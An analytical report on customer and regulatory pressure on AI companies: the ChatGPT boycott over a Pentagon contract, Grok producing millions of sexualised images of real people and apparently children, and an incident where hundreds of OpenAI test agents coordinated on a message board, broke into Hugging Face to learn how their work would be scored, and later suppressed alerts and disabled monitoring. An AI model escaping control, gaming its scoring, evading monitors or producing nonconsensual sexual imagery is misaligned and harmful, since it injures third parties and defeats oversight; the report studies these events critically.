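| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | about 25% |
| February | 42% | about 4% | about 25% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | about 25% |
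| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | about 25% |

ChatGPT's share fell by just over three percentage points in March, the first full month after the Pentagon deal, but it had fallen by about the same amount in February. It had been falling since at least August 2025, when it stood at 57%, and most of the loss went to Google's Gemini, which took no part in the dispute. Calcalist also reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed and more users left towards the end of 2025. The boycott may have kept the decline going for another month, but ChatGPT's figures show no clear sign of a larger effect.

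Claude's gain is much clearer, and it lasted. By May, about 17% of people using these apps used Claude, according to Apptopia. But most Claude users also used ChatGPT, and their share rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. Many people seem to have heard about Claude because of the dispute, tried it and kept both apps.

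Subscriptions matter more to OpenAI than free users do. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. By the end of June, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. About a quarter of those who had paid for both had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT.

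So about one subscriber in five left during the six months that included the boycott. At that rate, 36% would leave in a year. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates OpenAI's normal yearly loss at 41%, so these figures don't show an unusual loss during the boycott either. The comparison is rough because the receipts miss some cancellations and PitchBook's estimate may include the boycott. People who already paid for two chatbots were also more likely to drop one for ordinary reasons, such as saving money.

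The campaign's own numbers are even less reliable. Soon after the Pentagon deal, Outlook Business reported that 2.5 million people had pledged to join, but in June Everything-PR News put the number at 700,000. A running total of pledges should not fall, so at least one figure probably counted something else, such as people who had shared a post. People could also pledge without giving anything up, and many of them may never have paid for ChatGPT.

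If 700,000 subscribers paying $240 a year had really left, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. That is close to the value of the Pentagon contract, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts at up to $200 million, but less than 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Sacra estimates that OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second.

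ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. On 27 February, the day before uninstalls jumped, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers. CTV News reported in July that it had passed one billion users, later than it had hoped. By December it had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the December paying total includes business customers and February's did not. If we add the nine million business users that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives for February, the number of paying users grew by about 70% rather than doubling.

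### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI reacted before it could have known any of this. By 3 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he "shouldn't have rushed" the deal, according to The Week's *Why users are mass cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions* (2026). Altman also announced that OpenAI would add wording to the contract to rule out intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement to use the models.

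Four days of cancellations could not have hurt OpenAI's finances much, so Altman was probably responding to the publicity and what it might lead to. That fits King's finding about media attention. OpenAI was still growing, but it was losing market share and wanted to go public. Facebook was in a stronger position when advertisers left it in 2020.

The new wording was a real concession, but the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that the department describes as accidental. Customers also can't find out whether the terms protected anyone, because they can't see what happens on a classified network. The campaign did not make OpenAI give up the contract, and Brockman had already made his donations.

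### Polls and downloads

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held this view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the survey firm Verb, has noticed that people who say they oppose AI and data centres use AI anyway. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) presents this as hypocrisy.

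Apptopia estimates that about 43% of Americans with mobile phones have never used a chatbot app. Many of the worried people may be among them, which would explain part of the gap. But if 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast and 57% have used a chatbot app, at least 21% must belong to both groups, assuming that the two surveys describe the same population.

Those people aren't necessarily hypocrites. A student who cancels ChatGPT loses help with essays and does not slow AI down. The same student can sensibly want a law that slows every company at once, just as someone can drive a diesel car and vote for stricter limits on exhaust. People answering the poll say what they want for everyone, but when they buy a product they are choosing only for themselves, and nobody else's behaviour will change. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that the public doesn't care about safety, and better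 evidence that OpenAI can disregard most of that concern until it affects sales or the law.

Users' online discussions show a similar pattern. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked the topics of posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Ethical, legal and copyright concerns fell from 2.3% of posts to 0.7%, while privacy concerns rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. Privacy leaks hurt users themselves, while copyright disputes mostly concern other people's work. But users had not lost interest in how AI affects other people, since broader discussion of its risks and effects on society hardly changed, at about 4.5% of posts. People who post on Reddit are not typical customers, however.

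### What business customers ask for

Business customers should be better than individuals at demanding safety. They buy thousands of accounts at a time, employ lawyers and security specialists, and can refuse to sign until a supplier answers their questions. They also provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra.

Large customers mostly ask for terms that protect themselves. They commonly want a promise that the developer won't train its models on their data, an accounting firm's report on how it secures that data, and compensation if the service goes down. Many also want protection from copyright claims. In 2023 OpenAI promised to defend its business customers if someone sued them over ChatGPT's output, and to pay the costs. That promise protects the customers, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid output that artists could sue over.

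They also want products that do not change without warning. OpenAI lets organisations keep some older models for a limited time while they adapt their systems (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). This is sensible for a bank that has spent months testing one model, but it also allows a model with a known weakness to stay in use after a safer replacement is available.

Business buyers do protect other people when the law holds the buyers responsible. A hospital that could be sued over a chatbot's advice will ask how often the advice is wrong, and an employer covered by discrimination law will ask whether a recruitment tool is biased. Deng and colleagues found that such questions help employees at AI companies get safety work approved. But the hospital has no comparable reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, because the hospital would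 not pay for the damage and refusing to buy the model would not prevent the attack.

The Pentagon, an extreme example of a bulk buyer, used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he could not "in good conscience" give it unrestricted access. Anthropic lost the contract for keeping a safeguard, and the government threatened to label the company a risk to military supply chains. Thousands of small customers partly made up for the loss. Claude's revenue from purchases in its app rose 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day, according to Lee.

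Those purchases are the best evidence from these events that a safety commitment can win sales. But these customers rewarded a refusal they had read about in the news, and people may not reward careful testing that never makes the news. Claude's success with businesses is weaker evidence that safety sells. Claude is much more popular with businesses than with individuals, according to Apptopia, and Anthropic advertises itself as the careful developer, but businesses also buy Claude because it writes good code. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which supplier businesses chose when the safer model was worse at the job.

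### Why customers stay

Customers who are unhappy about safety may stay because leaving is too much trouble. ChatGPT remembers what users tell it, stores their old conversations and lets them build customised assistants. A new chatbot starts without any of this. Economists call the money, time and effort of moving *switching costs*. Anthropic tried to lower them by letting new users import their saved chatbot memories into Claude.

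Individual users can also try a rival without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one in five users of AI apps already used more than one. Using a second app makes it easier to leave later, as YipitData's figures for people who paid for both services suggest. But it also weakens the protest, since OpenAI may barely notice a customer who adds Claude and keeps ChatGPT.

Changing AI suppliers can be a large project for a business, which has to rewrite instructions tuned for one model, test the results, retrain staff and negotiate a new contract. Suppose a firm values a safer model at $100,000 a year, but switching costs $400,000. It would take four years to recover the cost, and its present supplier might catch up in six months. The supplier can therefore be somewhat less safe than its rivals without losing the firm. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI retains 88% of its business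 customers, far above the 59% implied by PitchBook's estimate for subscribers. Business customers may be more satisfied, but switching costs probably explain part of the difference.

Those who do leave have few alternatives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together held about 84% of the world market for AI assistants in May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Someone who objects to one company's donations can choose either of the other two. Switching did not help GPT-4o's admirers, because no competitor offered that model in its own chatbot, so their main source of power was complaining. Leaving is least effective for people who think that AI as a whole is moving too fast, since all three companies are racing to build more capable models.

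## Grok: sexualised images and the response of governments

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own website and app, and an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly to users' posts. From late December 2025, many users asked it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. A feature that X introduced on 29 December made this easy, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

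Users got the images they asked for, so they had no reason to leave, and the people pictured often had no subscription to cancel. But the harm was unusually easy to see, because Grok posted its images where victims, journalists and regulators could find them. Outsiders didn't need portable measuring equipment to show what was happening, as the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars did, or an insider's documents, as Meta's critics did. If governments can act quickly against any harm from AI, they should have been able to act quickly against this one.

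### How many images

On 22 January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published the best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had generated on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated there over 11 days from 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The group classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the total gives about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 100 of the sampled images (0.5%) were sexualised and appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,000.

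Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of three million, because a random sample of 20,000 should put the share of sexualised images within one percentage point of the true value. The figure for children rests on far fewer images, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Classification errors may matter more. heise online's *Analyses* notes that the group used AI to help sort the images, and people's ages are hard to judge from a picture. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so some of the three million may be harmless.

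A separate count supports the general scale. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of 4.4 million images posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The number of children is less certain. Another analysis, of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December, found only about 30 (0.15%) of girls or very young women in bikinis or transparent clothing. It covered different days and may have used a different age cutoff.

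### Pressure and response

The estimate of three million came out eight days after xAI's main restrictions in January, so it could not have caused them. Reporters had already shown the problem with much smaller counts. On 2 January, a Reuters review of ten minutes of requests to Grok found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | What Musk, X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | Musk jokes about a picture of a toaster in a bikini |
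| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself; victims complain in the press | X threatens to punish users who make illegal images |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline; Britain's prime minister refuses to rule out a ban on X | Grok's account on X limits image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | Musk accuses the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship |
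| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | xAI announces that X users can no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | xAI agrees to remove certain tools, and the block ends on 21 January |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 19 March | | xAI has by now limited image generation on Grok's own website and app to subscribers |

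One victim, Ashley St. Clair, is the mother of one of Musk's children. She said that users had altered photographs of her, including one from her childhood, and she sued xAI on 15 January.

nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the first restriction, a paywall, came on the day of Ofcom's deadline. A paywall probably reduces the number of sexualised images, and payment records can help police trace an abuser. But it also gave people who wanted to make such images a reason to subscribe, and Britain's technology secretary called it an insult. Anyone could still make the images for free with X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app.

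The second restriction went further and followed much heavier pressure. Two countries had already blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case two days earlier, and California announced its investigation on the day of the restriction. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) attributes the change to concern among regulators around the world. The dates don't show which of these pressures mattered most. But Particle.news reports that xAI also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal, which suggests that the company was paying attention to the law and not only to embarrassment.

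Of the government responses, blocking Grok is the most clearly linked to concessions from xAI and X. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had promised to remove the tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced additional safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

xAI imposed the second restriction sixteen days after launching the feature. That was faster than Meta, which took years to accept a time limit, but xAI could have switched off the new feature until it had built better safeguards. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic model within four days. The three-million estimate implies that Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so it may have produced nearly two million in the week between the French complaint and the paywall.

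### What users could still do

Ofcom (2026) called the change of 14 January "a welcome development" but rightly kept its investigation open. Engadget reported the following week that the standalone Grok app could still digitally undress real people, and verified users could reportedly still do it on X. Reuters later found that Grok would produce sexualised images of people even when the user said that those people had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June people were still using Grok to make such images.

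That last group of tests is the most damaging. Consent is hard to judge from a photograph, but here the testers told the system outright that there was none, so it could easily have refused.

The changes to the product only partly worked. Tests by reporters don't establish whether harm fell, because they show that a safeguard can fail but not how often ordinary users get past it. The number of public images probably fell, because casual users lost the free and public way of making them. The best check would be to draw another random sample of 20,000 images from X in the same way. Even that would miss images people make privately in the app, which nobody outside xAI can count.

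### Blocking, fines and criminal law

Indonesia ordered internet providers to block Grok 12 days after the editing feature appeared. It didn't have to prove that xAI had broken a particular duty or wait for the company's reply.

Britain's process for blocking a site is slower by design. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. The court may agree only where the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom usually imposes a fine, and seeks these orders only in the most serious cases of continuing failure to comply.

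The laws that apply to Grok set fines as a share of a company's revenue, so that a rich company can't treat them as a small fee:

| Law | Largest fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Ofcom |
| The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms | 6% of turnover | The European Commission, for the largest platforms |
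| The EU's AI Act, for the ban that began in December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |

The 6% figure comes from The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X* (2026), which covers a separate Irish investigation of how X handles complaints. For a company with €3 billion in annual revenue, these maximums would be €300 million, €180 million and €210 million.

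Criminal law mostly applies to the people who ask for the images. On 12 January the British government announced that an offence of creating intimate images without consent would take effect that week. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok, about half of them concerning images of children. But prosecuting users one at a time is slow when the tool can make thousands of images an hour. PoliticsHome reported that Britain also planned to make it an offence for technology firms to enable people to create AI images of child abuse, and to ban "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures.

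French prosecutors have taken the strongest action against the company itself. In February they searched X's Paris offices as part of an investigation that began with X's algorithms and grew to include the images. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April. He did not attend, and the prosecutors said they would continue without him.

### What the investigations had produced by December 2026

Ofcom contacted X within a week of the feature's launch and opened its case a week after that. Nearly eleven months later, it had neither fined X nor announced a provisional finding against it. Much of the delay is procedural. Ofcom says it must request information, write a provisional decision and give the company a full chance to reply before making a final one. These steps protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but they are not well suited to a case in which people are making new images every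 minute.

Ofcom's investigation led X to fix one fault, which had sometimes let users see pornography without proving their age. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok that prompted the case. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about duties to protect children from harmful content, saying this would let it move faster on illegal content, which includes intimate images made without consent and sexual images of children.

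The law also has a gap, and much of the problem moved into it. Ofcom's case covers X but not xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that British law restricts action against standalone chatbots. An image posted on X falls under the act, but the same image may not if a user makes it in Grok's app and keeps it on a phone. This gap might explain why the company's tightest restrictions were on X, but the public outcry over Grok's replies there would explain that just as well.

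The European Commission's case is about what X did before anyone complained. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that the Commission will also examine whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions. The case looks strong. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to assess it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

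On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided. The Commission's only fine against X so far, €120 million in late 2025, was for violations such as misleading blue checkmarks and followed a two-year investigation. At the same pace, a Grok case would end in early 2028. The fine did lead X to propose corrections, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

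X is asking an EU court to cancel the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). An American congresswoman had already called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. A regulator that takes on Musk's companies may therefore have to consider its country's relations with Washington as well as the evidence, a problem the American states that sued Meta did not have.

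California's investigation into whether xAI broke state law had apparently not led to a case like those other states brought against OpenAI. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Private lawsuits are also pending. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over images a Grok user had made of them, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

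### Why criticism had so little effect

Sam Altman changed OpenAI's Pentagon contract within days of a customer backlash that had barely affected its revenue. When Musk's companies faced a far more serious accusation over Grok's sexualised images, they responded with jokes. Journalists who asked xAI for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

Ownership explains part of the difference. Ireland's media regulator believes that Musk has "decisive influence" over X, and he controlled xAI as well. In most companies, an executive who ignored a scandal like this would have to answer to somebody. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk at first joined in, reposting pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. Employees who wanted the feature removed would have had to object to something the owner had publicly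 taken part in.

Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of the year. When a company has so few safety staff, outside complaints can't do much to strengthen them against their managers.

xAI sells Grok partly on its permissiveness, and advertised a "spicy" mode for videos as an expansion of creative freedom. Some subscribers presumably came for that, so a safeguard could drive away customers xAI had worked to attract. Publicity about what Grok would do may even have brought in more of them. According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, though this would be hard to prove. Boycott organisers usually assume that bad publicity hurts the target, which is doubtful here.

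Musk also presented limits as censorship, so giving way to critics would have looked like surrendering to people he had told his followers to distrust. Yet xAI tightened its rules four days after he made the accusation, while Ofcom was investigating and two countries were blocking Grok. His rhetoric seems to have helped the company resist public shaming much more than government pressure.

xAI's defence was that the users were responsible. X said that it removes illegal content, suspends the accounts behind it and works with the police, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make an illegal image will face the same consequences as someone who uploads one. On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." This doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000, which counted sexualised images and not only nude ones. But it also doesn't answer it.

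The users who asked for these images were to blame, but so was the company that supplied them. Someone who uploads an illegal image normally has to find or make it first, whereas Grok made such images on request and published them. Punishing the users leaves in place a tool that will make the same kind of images for others.

### Lawful images and the power to block

A ban on X would have blocked a great deal of lawful speech, even though Musk had an interest in calling the British government's threats censorship. People use X to report news and criticise ministers, including those who would have imposed the ban. Indonesia's block was narrower, but for three weeks it prevented every use of Grok because of one kind of use. A government that has blocked a service over widely condemned images may find it easier to block one over a political argument. Requiring a court's approval, as Britain does,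 reduces this danger but makes blocking somewhat slower.

Rules about the images themselves raise a smaller version of the problem. A picture of Bill Gates in a bikini is in poor taste, and he probably did not agree to it, but mocking powerful people is an old form of political speech. A teenager whose classmate makes a similar picture of her is in a very different position. Canadian legislators drew this line in April, when they amended a criminal bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images but voted down a proposal to include "sexualized or humiliating contexts". A company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue will also refuse some legal pictures, such as a swimwear shop's advertisement, though that harm is small next to what the victims of these images have suffered.

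A rule would be easier to defend if it covered only sexual images of children and sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. The EU has adopted roughly this rule.

### The European ban

Euronews (2026) reports that no single EU law specifically prohibited nudification before the ban. EU institutions provisionally agreed on the ban in May, and it took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the images appeared. It covers systems built to make sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it also covers systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second part matters more for Grok because Grok has many uses besides making these images. National authorities can take a product off the market, and victims can go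 to court themselves.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the Digital Services Act. The complaint is fair for X, which the Act already required to deal with the risk. But the Act's duties to assess such risks apply only to very large platforms, so they do not cover a small website that only undresses people in photographs.

Those websites may be harder to control. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that most of the biggest ones were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. One day is too soon to judge a law, but people could still turn to these websites if Grok refused their requests. In early January, one analysis estimated that Grok was producing 84 times as many sexualised images an hour as the five leading websites for such images. If even a few per cent of those requests moved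 to the websites, their business would multiply. A fine is unlikely to deter the operators of a site with no famous owner or offices in Europe, because they may never have to pay it.

The Commission is therefore also putting pressure on the companies that lead people to such tools. It has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Campaigners wrote to Apple and Google in January to demand that they remove Grok and X from their stores. Apple and Google have a great deal to lose in Europe, unlike the operator of an anonymous website.

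## The Hugging Face break-in: pressure over risks that customers cannot see

In early July 2026, OpenAI was still testing the models behind its agents, including one it never intended to sell, so nobody outside the company could see what the agents were doing. Grok's output, by contrast, was visible to anyone with an account on X.

The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many of the agents were stuck on impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software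 would score their work.

The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). ChatGPT kept working normally throughout, and OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data. ChatGPT subscribers could not have noticed the danger and had no harm to complain about.

### How the break-in became public

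Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by a system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose model the agents used. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the break-in itself. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an alert on 19 July led staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems, which they connected to Hugging Face the next day.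 Even by that account, OpenAI noticed eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had told the public.

Some people at OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far this had gone. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, but it did not use any on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

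OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards. If a model refuses to attack anything, a test can't measure how much harm someone could do with it after getting around the refusals. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without making them less capable. The Raines similarly complain that OpenAI had a precaution for ChatGPT and did not use it where it was needed.

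Outside OpenAI, only Hugging Face had much chance of noticing the break-in. It runs its own AI software to look for intrusions, and a smaller company might have missed this one. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The counts don't show how serious the incidents were, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. But by these figures it had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents, so customers and watchdogs could not judge the rest for themselves.

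Admitting to the break-in may not have hurt OpenAI's business much. The announcement described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That may be unfair, but a business looking for a model to test its own defences could well have read the news as a recommendation.

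### Six days inside OpenAI

Other technology companies and reporters pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report. On 25 July Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. On 28 July METR publicly described what an independent investigation should cover, and a day later it agreed with OpenAI to carry one out.

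OpenAI had been working with outside security advisers since early in the incident, so it may have planned to invite METR anyway. Still, it agreed to an outside investigation within eight days of its announcement, though no law or court order required it to. Hugging Face's complaint had more influence than an ordinary customer's because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and could have contradicted OpenAI's account.

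Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They talked at length with nine of its researchers and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

| Within the agreed scope | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part and what instructions they had | Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern |
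| What the agents did, and in what order | How training had produced the behaviour |
| How the agents reasoned and worked together | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective |
| Whether they tried to hide what they did | Whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate |
| Whether the design of the test contributed | How far the agents would have gone in other circumstances |

The information in the left-hand column is enough to establish what happened. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI was careless, or a company deciding whether to trust it, would need more of the information in the right-hand column. METR had said that a full investigation should look for the causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would deal with them. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

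METR couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems directly. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that its agents made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, and it could not rule out that its agents had lied.

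OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from cuts the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 records that it had selected with a simple, broad search. Earlier, it had given them about 285 that it had picked for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI cooperated more than the original two-day agreement required, and METR says this substantially changed the report.

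### California sues and the FTC demands records

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. By comparison, state attorneys general took about two years to go from investigating Instagram to suing Meta. Bonta had an unusually clear event to investigate, and OpenAI had already admitted it.

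The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, much as eight other states had alleged a month earlier. It also claims that OpenAI's way of developing AI is a public nuisance. The nuisance claim suits the case better because it covers danger to people who have never used ChatGPT or read OpenAI's statements about it.

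Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the state appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is partly true, and METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents. But a company that knows about an industry-wide hazard has, if anything, less excuse for leaving its monitors off. OpenAI also cited its technical report, METR's investigation and its stronger safeguards as evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

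The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a judge counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, or about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue based on Sacra's estimate for the second quarter. If the judge instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, the total for a million customers would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices the state objects to, and is seeking a court order to change those practices. As with Meta, the order would probably improve safety more than the money would.

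A court can also compel OpenAI to hand over records, which METR could not do. That power matters to Bonta, who alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no judge had ruled on either account.

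Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its own investigation by the end of September, amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the commission sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Curi's unnamed source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the commission also planned to make senior executives testify.

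In 2025 the FTC had asked seven companies about chatbots and children as part of a general study. The new demands are more threatening because the FTC uses this kind to collect evidence for possible lawsuits. Its powers here still concern consumers, so to bring a case over a break-in that harmed another business, it would have to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. Asking for marketing materials would help it do that. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models, according to a later Axios report, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

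### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI announced most of its changes on 26 August, before Bonta's subpoena or the FTC's demands. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this training was still on hold. It now requires monitoring software whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. If a severe alert goes off, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

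These are bigger concessions than a parental control, and OpenAI says the work has caused significant costs and delays. But OpenAI had reasons to do it besides outside pressure. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of a group of computers that OpenAI uses for research. Companies normally repair their own networks after a break-in, whether or not anyone complains. OpenAI also says it strengthened the safeguards partly because its next model, Astra, was more capable than the models in the tests.

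There is little public evidence on how well the changes work, because METR's investigation excluded them. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The new monitoring may have been weak, or OpenAI may have found more problems because it was looking harder. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many agents OpenAI ran and how many it checked.

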